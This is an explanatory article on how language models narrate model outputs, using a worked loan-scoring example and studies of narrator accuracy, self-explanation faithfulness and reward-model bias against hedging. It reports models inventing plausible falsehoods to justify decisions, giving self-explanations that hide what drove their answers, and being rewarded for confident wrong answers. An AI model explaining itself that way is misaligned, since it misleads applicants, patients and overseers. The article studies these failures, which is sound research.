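# Prompting language models to state uncertainty, alternative explanations and counterfactuals when they explain model outputs

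## How language models explain a model's output

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to write text of its own. One of its newer uses is to explain the output of another model or its own. For example, when a bank's scoring software refuses a loan, a language model may write the applicant a paragraph on why. A doctor may ask a chatbot for a diagnosis and then for its reasons. The wording of the prompt, the instruction that the language model receives, strongly influences the kind of explanation it gives. A prompt that asks only for a clear explanation usually produces a single, confident one. A prompt can also ask how uncertain the output is, which other explanations would fit it, and what change to the input would have reversed it.

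Part of the demand for such explanations is legal. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to a meaningful explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring.

The loan and diagnosis examples differ in what information the explainer has. In the loan example, the explained model (the model whose output needs explaining) is a separate program. Other software computes technical data about its prediction, and the language model acts as a narrator that turns the data into prose. The narrator has only its prompt and general knowledge from training, so if the prompt omits a fact about the prediction, the narrator can only leave it out or guess. In the diagnosis example, the language model gives a self-explanation, meaning it explains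 its own answer. However, the reasons it writes down are not guaranteed to come from the computation that produced the answer.

### Attribution

Most narrators work from an attribution: a set of numbers, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to the output. A small invented loan model shows where such numbers come from. It scores an applicant's risk as

$$\text{risk} = 0.22 + 0.20A + 0.05B + 0.05C + 0.20BC$$

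where A is high existing debt, B is a job held for under a year and C is a long repayment term. Each is 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 if it does not. The bank refuses any application that scores 0.50 or above. One applicant has all three, so A = B = C = 1, and scores 0.72. The last term matters only when B and C occur together: a new job and a long repayment term are each a small worry to this model, and in combination a large one.

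SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is the most widely used attribution method for data in tables. It takes from cooperative game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and the payoff is the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline score. Suppose that the features arrive one at a time, in every possible order. Each arrival moves the score by some amount, and a feature's Shapley value is the average of the moves it makes over all the orders. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, write this as

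$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all features, S is a group of features added before feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term f(x_S) is the model's score when only the features in S count as present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the square bracket is the change in score from adding i to S.

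Take as the baseline an applicant with A = B = C = 0, who scores 0.22. High debt adds 0.20 whenever it arrives, because no other term in the formula contains A, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The effect of the new job depends on whether the long repayment term has arrived already:

| Features already present | Share of orders | Score without B | Score with B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
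| A | 1/6 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| A and C | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

B adds 0.05 in half of the orders and 0.25 in the other half, which averages to 0.15. B and C have the same role in the formula, so C also gets 0.15. The three values sum to 0.50, and adding the baseline of 0.22 gives the score of 0.72. Shapley values and the baseline always sum to the prediction, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

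Shapley values split the joint term of 0.20 equally between the job and the repayment term. A simpler model with no joint term, 0.22 + 0.20A + 0.15B + 0.15C, would give this applicant the same score and the same three Shapley values, so someone who sees only the values can't tell which of the two models made the decision.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the other common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the input and records the explained model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, often a linear one, to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution. Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025), in *LLMs for Explainable AI*, note that with after-the-fact methods of both kinds, a slight change in the input can alter the explanation substantially even when the prediction stays the same.

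### From numbers to prose

Few loan applicants could say what a SHAP value of +0.135 means. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) presents XAIstories, a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into stories. The explained model makes a prediction, SHAP software computes the attribution, and a script puts both into a prompt. The prompt describes the data set and its features, explains how SHAP works, and gives the predicted class and whether the prediction was correct. It then asks for a "plausible, fluent story" about why the model could have predicted this outcome. The story has to keep to the features with the largest absolute SHAP values, end with a summary and be at most eight sentences long. The prompt ends with a table of every feature's value and SHAP value.

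*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between a narrator and a grader, both built on GPT-4o. The narrator's prompt sets the task, defines the input fields and lists each feature's name, value and contribution. For a house-price model, one entry gives a living area of 2,090 square feet and a contribution of 16,382.07. A line of context states that the model predicts house prices, so the narrator can infer that the contribution is in dollars. The narrator then generates a sentence to the effect that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. Users can add a few of their own narratives as style examples.

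The grader scores each narrative on accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness, and a live system can use the scores to hide poor narratives. None of these criteria covers uncertainty, so a narrative can get full marks even if it leaves out how much people should rely on the prediction.

Zytek and colleagues also ran into the limits of the information in a narrator's prompt. In their data set on malware in PDF files, the handwritten examples used comparative phrases such as "the larger file size", and narratives in that style scored zero for accuracy. They thought the grader probably marked the comparisons as wrong because it had no data on how large such files usually are. Their remedy was to supply more information wherever users want comparative words.

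Later systems give the narrator more information. Van den Bulck and colleagues' prompt includes averages or distributions for accepted applicants, the predicted probability and the decision threshold, and it instructs the narrator to advise the applicant on what to do next. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds a checking loop in which one component extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the finished narrative, compares them with the SHAP table, and has the narrator correct any mismatch. These measures make the narrative match the table more closely, but they would not help a narrator find the joint term in the loan model, because the table no longer contains it.

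Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024), in *LLMs for XAI*, showed 20 people the same SHAP explanations as bar charts and as narratives written by a language model. Twelve preferred the narratives overall and four preferred the charts. On a five-point scale, the narratives averaged 4.55 for being clear and understandable and 4.17 for being sufficiently detailed, while the charts averaged 3.57 and 2.99. The sample was small, and the study used only the narratives rated best in an earlier round.

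Martens and colleagues tested comprehension as well as preference, with 68 respondents in the role of bank employees. When respondents had to pick the sentence that best summed up why an applicant got a good or poor rating, 83.8% chose correctly after reading a story and 33.8% after looking at a SHAP plot. The stories also helped them answer a question about how a change in two features would affect the decision (64.7% against 48.5%). When they had to match a statement to the explanation, the difference was not significant. The first gap was probably so large partly because XAIstories end with a summary and the task was to choose one.

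Lay readers preferred the stories because a story connects a few features to the decision, while a plot shows a weight for every feature, sometimes dozens, and readers must work out how they affect the outcome. Data scientists, who can read the plots, were less enthusiastic. In the same research, 91.7% of them expected the stories to make lay readers more confident in their understanding, but only 38.9% said the stories did this for them. Five complained that the stories relied on assumptions that might not hold, and one described this as "postulating beyond the facts".

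### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader and faithful if it accurately reflects what drove the explained model's output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *From Plausible to Actionable* and warn that high plausibility can mask a lack of faithfulness. In the XAIstories prompt, Martens and colleagues explicitly ask for plausibility but not faithfulness. In their example loan story, the applicant lives in "their own house", but the table above it lists the housing as rented. A case worker without the table would have no reason to question this detail.

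Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how often language models make errors when they explain a model's output. They had five language models narrate 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four data sets, in lending, employment and education, and compared each narrative with the SHAP values for that decision. The most common error was a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values, which they call a plausible falsehood. Usually the language model presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome.

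One data set concerned employees whom a model expected to leave their company. In every case, having one to five years of work experience counted towards a prediction that the employee would stay. The small language model GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 narratives, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. In another data set, on school performance, two language models described students who had never failed a class as having "faced challenges in the past". All three features in the prompt pointed towards passing, but the students were predicted to fail, and the language models invented a reason for the prediction.

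Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the direction of a feature's influence correctly 98.6% of the time, while GPT-4o mini did so 71.2% of the time. Using a better model therefore removes most of these errors, at least on short tables of three features.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. In the German credit data that the same researchers used, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, and so did a credit history labelled "critical". An explanation that reports this correctly will puzzle many readers.

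Comparing a narrative with the SHAP table also misses some errors, because the table is a summary of the explained model. For the loan applicant, a narrative that presents the new job and the long repayment term as separate influences of 0.15 each would match the table exactly, but it would misdescribe a model in which most of their effect comes from the combination.

### What a model can know about itself

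When a language model explains its own answer, there is usually no table to check the explanation against, so it matters whether the model has any special knowledge of its own workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the optimistic view, the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that with the right prompting, a model can draw on internal variables that an outside observer could not reliably recover from its behaviour, and that this gives it an advantage in interpreting itself.

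Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt self-explanations because, they argue, the same text-generating process produces both the answer and the explanation, and that process has no access to information about how the answer arose. Some experiments fit their view. Song and colleagues (2026), reviewed in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, found that models could predict their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they could predict that of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which models saw multiple-choice examples where the correct choice always came first. The models followed this pattern in their own answers, but their explanations generally left it out and offered some other justification.

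Other results suggest the opposite. The same review describes an experiment by Lindsey (2025) in which a researcher inserted the internal representation of a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials, the model named the concept. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) presents evidence that a model trained to explain itself using fixed targets described its own behaviour better than those targets did.

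The broadest evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with each pair differing in a detail or two, such as a patient's age. Five other language models tried to predict a model's answer to one question from its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that self-explanations contain no self-knowledge.

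Self-explanations are still far from reliable. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked about a car that would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, so the principle was a plausible explanation but had not determined the model's choice.

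A self-explanation may also match behaviour for the wrong reasons. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's description of itself fits what it does from whether the description arises from the process it describes. A model could describe itself accurately by drawing on general information about how similar models behave, much as a person might correctly guess their own biases from a psychology textbook. The results of Mayne and colleagues bear mainly on the fit with behaviour. Their comparison with outside explainers also suggests that models have some access to their own computation, but it does not establish that any single explanation came from that access. It is therefore safer to treat self-explanations as informative on average, but any particular one as unverified.

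### One story about one refusal

Suppose now that a narrator receives the three Shapley values for the loan applicant, the score of 0.72, the threshold of 0.50 and an instruction to explain the refusal clearly to a customer. A typical result would run something like this:

> We declined your application because we assessed your risk at 0.72, above our limit of 0.50. The most important factor was your high existing debt. Your short time in your current job and the long repayment term you requested also counted equally against you. Together, these factors indicate a higher risk that you would have difficulty repaying the loan.

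The story gives the correct figures, the right order of features and the right direction for each feature's effect. A grader like Explingo's would deduct few points. But the story leaves out how uncertain the model's score is. It also omits alternative explanations, which are other accounts of the refusal that the same evidence does not rule out. For example, the job and the repayment term might matter mostly in combination. And it gives no counterfactual flip, a changed input for which the model would have approved the loan. An applicant who reads that debt was the most important factor may well start paying it off without knowing whether that would have been enough.

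In the position paper *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) proposed prompting language models to state uncertainty, alternative explanations and counterfactuals, so that the models act as devil's advocates towards a technical explanation instead of merely translating it. They offered their prompts as a starting point and left testing their effectiveness to later experiments.

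## Why plain explanation prompts leave out doubt and alternatives

Five causes could produce a letter like the one to the loan applicant, which is accurate but leaves out uncertainty, alternative explanations and counterfactuals:

- The prompt lacks the necessary information.
- The instruction asks for short, simple prose and leaves no room for doubt.
- The language model prefers a coherent story and bends the facts to fit it.
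- Training on people's preferences has rewarded confident answers.
- A model that explains itself has already committed to the answer it has to explain.

Several of these can be at work in the same explanation, and they have different remedies.

### The prompt lacks the information

No instruction can make a narrator report a fact it doesn't have. Suppose the loan applicant asks whether a longer time in the job would have led to approval. The narrator can subtract the job's Shapley value of 0.15 from the score of 0.72 to get 0.57, which is still above the limit of 0.50 and suggests the answer is no. But with B = 0 the model's formula gives 0.22 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.47, and the bank would have approved the loan. The subtraction is wrong because it removes only part of the joint term, while setting B to 0 removes all of it. To answer correctly, the narrator needs someone to run the model on the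 changed application and put the result in the prompt.

In practice, narrators fill this gap with guesses. Van den Bulck and colleagues reproduce a narrative that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a German loan applicant with a predicted risk of 70%, against a threshold of 25%. The narrative got full marks on all their accuracy measures, but it included advice that the most effective next step would be to ask for a much shorter loan, ideally close to 18 months. That advice may be sound, but the narrator could not check it. The prompt gave the average loan length among approved applicants, which was about 18 months, but not what the model would predict for this applicant with an 18-month loan.

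Narrators reliably report a number when the prompt contains it and requires them to include it. Van den Bulck and colleagues' prompt gave the predicted probability and required the narrator to explain it. All five language models stated it correctly in every narrative, except for Ministral 14B, a small model, which did so in 90.5% of its narratives on one data set.

Missing information is enough to explain why narrators leave out counterfactuals. It is less clear that it explains why they leave out uncertainty, because a prompt often contains some grounds for doubt, such as an input that looks odd. If missing information were the only cause, narrators would mention those grounds.

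### Five experiments on energy forecasts

Lukassen and colleagues tested a case of this kind. The model being explained forecasts a French household's electricity use one week ahead from its use in the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote narratives explaining the forecasts for 60 test weeks. In the prompt, the researchers supplied the forecast, the inputs, the SHAP values and three measures of the model's typical error, and asked for help making a lay user understand why the model made the forecast and how much confidence to place in it.

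The narrators addressed confidence only in general terms. For one week in November 2009, the model forecast 175.44 kilowatt-hours (kWh). GPT-4o wrote that the user could "reasonably trust the prediction" and should allow a margin of 25 kWh. The household used 208.20 kWh, almost 33 more than forecast. The margin of 25 was the model's typical error over the test weeks, and the prompt contained no error estimate for that week.

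In the last of their five experiments, the researchers created out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the model's training data. They altered the record of previous weeks to give the household extremely low electricity use in the cold months and extremely high use in the warm ones. They reran the model and the SHAP software and had the narrators explain the new forecasts. Language-model judges saw the inputs, the SHAP values and the error measures, with or without the narrative, and had to decide whether each forecast was reliable.

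The judges recognised 30% of the forecasts from altered inputs as unreliable when they had no narrative, and 15% when they had one. The narratives made little difference on ordinary weeks, when the judges correctly accepted 95.0% of forecasts without them and 98.3% with them.

The judges were again GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-R1 accounted for most of this result. Its detection rate fell from 55.0% to 29.2%, while GPT-4o's, which was already low, fell from 5.0% to 0.8%.

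As a judge, DeepSeek-R1 found 55% of the altered inputs and wrongly rejected only 10% of the ordinary ones, using the same kinds of data it had received as a narrator. The judge's prompt included an instruction to consider whether the inputs looked normal for the time of year. The narrator's prompt included a question about confidence but no request to check the inputs or give a warning, and Lukassen and colleagues report that the narratives presented the misleading attributions as if they made sense. DeepSeek-R1 therefore already had much of the necessary information as a narrator but lacked the request to check it. GPT-4o missed 95% of the altered inputs even when asked to look, so a better request alone would probably not have been enough for it. It might also have needed a list of normal values for each season.

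Lukassen and colleagues do not settle on a reason. They suggest that the prompt may have been too narrow, that the focus on SHAP values may have led the language models to neglect general knowledge, or that the models were less able to spot such anomalies than expected.

The other four experiments tested whether narratives help with ordinary forecasts. Together, the five produced 2,730 judgments.

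| Judge's task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, with a placebo as control | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast would move if three inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error of a new forecast after five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast from altered inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

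None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. The samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit, especially in the fourth row, where the estimate was very imprecise.

The placebo was a real narrative written for a different week. Judges rated their confidence from 1 to 5, averaging 3.81 with no narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The rise was significant for the right narrative and narrowly missed significance for the wrong one, and the two didn't differ significantly. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever its content. The effect was small, about a tenth of a point, and in their first experiment a narrative didn't significantly raise confidence when judges already had the SHAP values and error measures.

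A narrative that doesn't mention a strange input can do more harm than no narrative, at least to a reader like DeepSeek-R1. The figures don't show how people would respond, because the judges were the same two language models that had written the narratives.

### The instruction asks for simple, fluent prose

People who design narrators usually write their prompts to get text for lay readers. Suh and colleagues observe that these prompts often tell language models to explain a technical result as simply and naturally as possible. They argue that users are then more likely to accept a smoothed-over explanation without questioning it. They also expect a request such as "Help me make sense..." to produce a single plausible narrative, but they tested neither claim.

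Van den Bulck and colleagues prompted the narrator for a coherent narrative of at most 250 words and told it not to discuss model internals, algorithms or training details. A narrator that followed this strictly could not tell the loan applicant that a new job counts against them mainly when the repayment term is long, or that the model had been trained on few applicants like them. The researchers told the narrator to explain why the decision happened and which features mattered most, but not whether the listed features were enough to explain it.

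A word limit also means that adding one kind of content leaves less room for others. In the law school admissions data set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes added a disclaimer that the applicant's gender and race had played no part in the decision. Narratives with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for those without one. Narratives about non-white applicants included the disclaimer most often, and they covered 14.7% of these features when the prompt disclosed race and 28.0% when it did not. A sentence about uncertainty or an alternative explanation would have to fit in the same limited space.

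Short, simple prose can still express doubt, however. Lukassen and colleagues set a stricter length limit of six bullet points and 200 words, and also asked for plain language. Yet three of the six points in GPT-4o's narrative for the November week covered reliability, error margin and confidence, because the researchers had asked about confidence in the prompt. The topics specified in a prompt therefore probably matter more than the style instructions.

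Neither team varied the style instruction, so the size of its effect is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to keep the data in the prompt the same and change only the instruction's wording.

### The model prefers a coherent story

A language model learns expectations from its training text, for example that savings help a loan application and missed payments hurt it. Sometimes an attribution contradicts these expectations. The contradiction is useful to a reader because it may point to a flaw in the explained model, a quirk in that model's training data or a combined effect that the attribution doesn't show. If the language model misreports the attribution to match its expectations, the reader has no reason to look for another explanation.

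The narrators in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study often changed facts in this way. To score the narratives from all four data sets, the researchers used a separate language model, Grok 4.20, to extract the value, direction of influence and rank that each narrative gave for the three features with the largest SHAP values. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

| Narrator | Feature values correct | Direction correct | Rank correct |
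|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The narrator models copied feature values well but were much worse at stating whether a feature had counted for or against the person. In 86% of these direction errors, the narrative presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. The two small models, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini, made this mistake with more than half of all favourable features, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it with 3%.

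Van den Bulck and colleagues found two mechanisms behind these errors, one of which is that a prior expectation overrides the attribution. The clearest example is the work-experience feature in the employee data, whose direction GPT-4o mini nearly always reversed. In the German credit data, three favourable values that sound bad, such as having no checking account, made up 43% of the direction errors. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. GPT-4o mini also tended to name the checking account as the most important feature, whatever its SHAP rank.

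Such errors can affect some groups more than others even when the narrator ignores group membership. In the employee data, 53% of the women and 26% of the men had one to five years of experience, the value that triggered the reversal. As a result, GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature in 37% of the women's narratives and 70% of the men's. Relabelling young employees as older, with the rest of their data unchanged, barely moved accuracy on the top feature, from 34% to 32%, so the age label did not cause the errors.

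In the other mechanism, the narrator invents a reason because nothing in the prompt seems to support the decision. This happened with the students whose three listed features all pointed towards passing, a third of the cases in the school data. The school model flagged any student with a predicted risk of failure of 10% or more, so a student with a largely favourable record could still be flagged. The prompt gave both the risk and the threshold, so a narrator could have accurately written that the main features were encouraging but the school's limit was very low. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B instead described strengths as weaknesses.

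GPT-4o mini sometimes also changed the facts. It wrote that employees who had received outside job offers had "had limited external offers", and that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. It had replaced each employee's value with the one most common among employees who received the favourable decision, then based its explanation on that value.

The main objection to this account is that these errors may come mostly from a lack of skill rather than a preference for coherence. Accuracy rose with the price of the narrator model, and the two most expensive narrators made few such mistakes under the same instructions. A model that keeps better track of its prompt would make fewer errors whatever kind of story it tends to produce. But a lack of skill alone doesn't explain why the errors tend so strongly to justify the decision. The most likely explanation is that language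 models fill gaps with the details that would usually be expected, and that stronger models have fewer gaps.

A more accurate narrator doesn't necessarily express doubt, either. Van den Bulck and colleagues measured whether the narratives got the supplied facts right, which features they mentioned and how positive they sounded. A narrative could score perfectly on the facts and still give a single confident account, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's advice about the 18-month loan shows.

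### Preference training rewards confident answers

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on preferences. People or other language models compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, one form of this training, developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical construction in scientific writing, points out that this process can turn even a slight preference among raters into a strong habit.

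If raters prefer confident answers, training on their preferences could teach a language model to leave out doubt. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this happens, because raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty and often choose a slightly wrong but confident answer over an accurate, hedged one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) similarly states that raters tend to favour the more assertive answer when choosing between two. Both papers cite earlier work for these claims.

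There is more direct evidence on reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the one that led a major public ranking. They took questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and gave each reward model two versions of an answer. One version stated the answer directly. The other began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank the versions like this:

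$$r(\text{correct, direct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, direct})$$

Here r is the score. Under this ranking, hedging can lower the score of a correct answer somewhat, since the doubt was unnecessary, but it raises the score of a wrong one.

All five reward models gave a wrong answer a significantly higher score when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. A language model trained with such a reward model would get higher rewards for sounding sure, even when it is wrong.

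Fein and colleagues also checked whether the reward models favoured higher confidence for correct answers. They attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label got the best score. The correlation between the preferred label and the answer's correctness ranged from almost zero to 0.35, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The bias turned out to be fairly easy to reduce. The researchers averaged a reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a score) over hedged answers and over direct answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, scaled to length 1, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations h before the model computed its score:

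$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

After this change, all five reward models penalised hedging less, and their average accuracy on a broad benchmark stayed at 70.1%. Each model still scored direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, but it now scored hedged answers higher where it had ranked them wrongly.

These results do not directly show why a narrator omits doubt. Fein and colleagues tested reward models and did not examine how much of the bias language models learn from them. They used short answers with one vague, standard hedge. Reward models might not apply the same penalty to a specific statement in an explanation, such as that a score is close to the threshold.

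Some developers collect preferences that reward doubt. UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 answer pairs rated by GPT-4, includes an honesty principle under which language models should express uncertainty about a problem. Under the rating instructions in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), answers are judged on whether their confidence matches their correctness, and they get credit for uncertainty that identifies where the possible mistake lies. Preference training therefore doesn't have to suppress doubt. Its effect depends on what the raters and the reward model favour, which companies rarely publish for their commercial models.

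A prompt can at least partly override any habit that preference training creates. GPT-4o wrote about error margins when Lukassen and colleagues asked it about confidence. Preference training therefore better explains why models leave out doubt by default than why they would leave it out when clearly asked for it.

### A self-explainer has already committed to its answer

A language model writes text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. When a doctor gets a diagnosis of pneumonia from a chatbot and then asks why the answer is pneumonia, the chatbot generates its explanation from text that already contains the diagnosis. The question also presupposes that the diagnosis is correct. Reasons for pneumonia are therefore a more natural continuation of the text than reasons against it.

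The evidence for this cause is indirect, because Van den Bulck and colleagues and Lukassen and colleagues studied only narrators. But like a model explaining its own answer, the narrators of the school data had to explain a decision that was already fixed. When the listed features pointed the other way, Mistral Large and Ministral 14B made up reasons that agreed with the decision. A model may do the same when it explains its own answer. GPT-5.2's explanation in the car experiment fits this pattern, since the principle it gave supported its first choice but did not predict its second.

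Other results suggest that a fixed answer is only part of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to explain the same fixed decisions about students and got the direction of influence right 97.7% of the time, so being committed to an answer evidently doesn't force a model to distort the evidence. Users who write a plain prompt ask only for reasons in favour, and a self-explanation may omit other reasons simply because nobody requested them.

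Asking for the considerations on each side before the answer could weaken the commitment, but only if the answer was not already determined before the model wrote it. We can't tell whether it was from the order of the text alone.

### Which causes a change of wording could remove

Rewording the prompt could remove the limits it imposes. A designer can allow more words, lift a ban on discussing the model and ask the narrator to check for unusual inputs. The results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that asking for this check can make a large difference when the language model can recognise the problem. Rewording might also make a self-explainer less committed to its answer, but there is much less evidence for this.

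If the narrator lacks information, the designer has to supply it. A narrator for the loan model would need the model's scores for changed applications, including the score of 0.47 without the new job, and a measure of how often the model is wrong about applicants with similar scores. If a designer asks for a counterfactual without supplying the scores for changed applications, the narrator may make one up. For unusual inputs, Lukassen and colleagues suggest a separate warning, computed by comparing the input with the training data and shown before the narrative so that fluent prose can't obscure it.

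The tendency to distort facts is harder to fix by rewording the prompt. Van den Bulck and colleagues explained in their prompt what a positive or negative SHAP value meant and gave the value for each of the three features, but the small models still reversed many of them. Someone who builds a narrator usually can't retrain the language model but can choose a more accurate one.

The bias towards confident answers comes from training, so a prompt can only counter it case by case. Developers can correct the reward model, as Fein and colleagues did, or train the model directly to express doubt honestly. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) takes the second approach. Its annotators compared how well two versions of an assistant conveyed uncertainty, under instructions that discouraged formulaic hedges. In an explanation, a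 narrator that adds "I'm not entirely sure" to every sentence gives the loan applicant no more information than one that never expresses doubt.

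## Uncertainty: what an explanation can be unsure of, and how to ask for it

A request to "state the uncertainty" of the loan refusal could refer to four kinds of uncertainty. The applicant might repay after all. The bank's model might be unreliable for applicants like this one. The attribution might depend on arbitrary choices in the software that computed it. The language model might have misdescribed any of these. Each needs its own measurement, and a language model that confuses them can mislead the reader even if the number it quotes is correct.

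### Four uncertainties in one refusal

The score of 0.72 is the explained model's probability that the applicant will fail to repay. If it is accurate, about 72 of every 100 applicants with the same three facts would fail to repay. The bank can't tell from these facts alone whether this applicant would be one of them.

Doubt about the model itself is doubt about whether 0.72 is the right score. Suppose the bank retrains its model five times, each on a different random sample of its past loans, and the five versions score the applicant at 0.47, 0.63, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.78. Four of these scores lead to a refusal and one to an approval, because 0.47 is below the limit of 0.50. Another applicant might score between 0.54 and 0.56 in every version. Those scores are much closer to the limit than 0.72, yet all five lead to a refusal. A score's distance from the limit is therefore a poor guide to how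 far one can trust the model.

*A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for language models' answers, between outcome variability and model uncertainty. Outcome variability is the range of results that may occur even when the relevant facts are known. For example, a drive across Manhattan may take 20 to 45 minutes, even for someone who knows the distance and the time of day. Model uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, for example about a car released after the language model's training, and more data can reduce it.

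The attribution can also change while the model and the score stay the same. The Shapley values in the refusal letter used a baseline applicant with none of the three risk factors. Suppose an analyst instead uses the bank's typical customer, who asks for a long repayment term. The baseline score is now 0.27. High debt still adds 0.20, the long term adds nothing because the baseline already has it, and the new job adds 0.25. The baseline and the three values still sum to 0.72, but the most important factor is now the job, not the debt. LIME can also give different numbers on a second run because it uses randomly altered copies of the input, and two attribution methods can give conflicting results.

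Finally, the language model's confidence in its own text may vary. For example, it might add that a new job "suggests an unstable income", which is a guess about why the explained model produced its output and does not appear in any table.

| Uncertainty | Question about the refusal | Source of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the explained model | How likely is it that the applicant won't repay? | The score: 0.72 |
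| Doubt about the model | Would another version of the model agree? | Retraining: four of five versions would |
| Instability of the attribution | Is debt still the top factor with another baseline? | Rerunning SHAP: no, the job is |
| The language model's doubt | Do the data support what the letter claims? | Stated confidence, repeated sampling, checks against the data |

All four kinds of uncertainty apply to self-explanations too. A chatbot that diagnoses pneumonia gives that diagnosis some probability, another version of the chatbot might disagree, and the reasons it gives may change when the doctor asks again. It may also be uncertain whether those reasons led to the diagnosis. But a doctor can't retrain a commercial model and usually can't see its internal probabilities, so the doctor has to rely on prompts and repeated questions.

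### Passing measured values to the narrator

To report doubt about the model, the narrator needs someone to run the retrained versions and put their scores in the prompt:

> The model scored this applicant 0.72, and the bank refuses applicants who score 0.50 or above. Five retrained versions of the model scored the same applicant 0.47, 0.63, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.78. Explain the refusal. Report the score and, separately, how many of the five versions would have approved the loan. Give no other figure for confidence or reliability.

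The word "separately" is meant to keep the narrator from writing that the bank is "72% sure" of its decision. The ban on other figures guards against a mistake GPT-4o made with the energy forecasts of Lukassen and colleagues, when it presented the forecasting model's typical error as the margin for one particular week. A designer can report the attribution in the same way, by listing the top factor under each of several baselines.

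This method can't reveal a weakness that the measurement misses. All five versions learned from samples of the same past loans. If the bank has rarely lent to self-employed people, the versions may agree closely on an inaccurate score for one of them. The bank would also need to check whether the applicant resembles the people in its training data.

Some measures also indicate where the doubt comes from. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, add a component to a diagnostic model that tries to rebuild each patient's data from the model's compressed internal version of it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the patient is unlike those in the training data. The uncertainty of a prediction is then

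$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat{x}_j|$$

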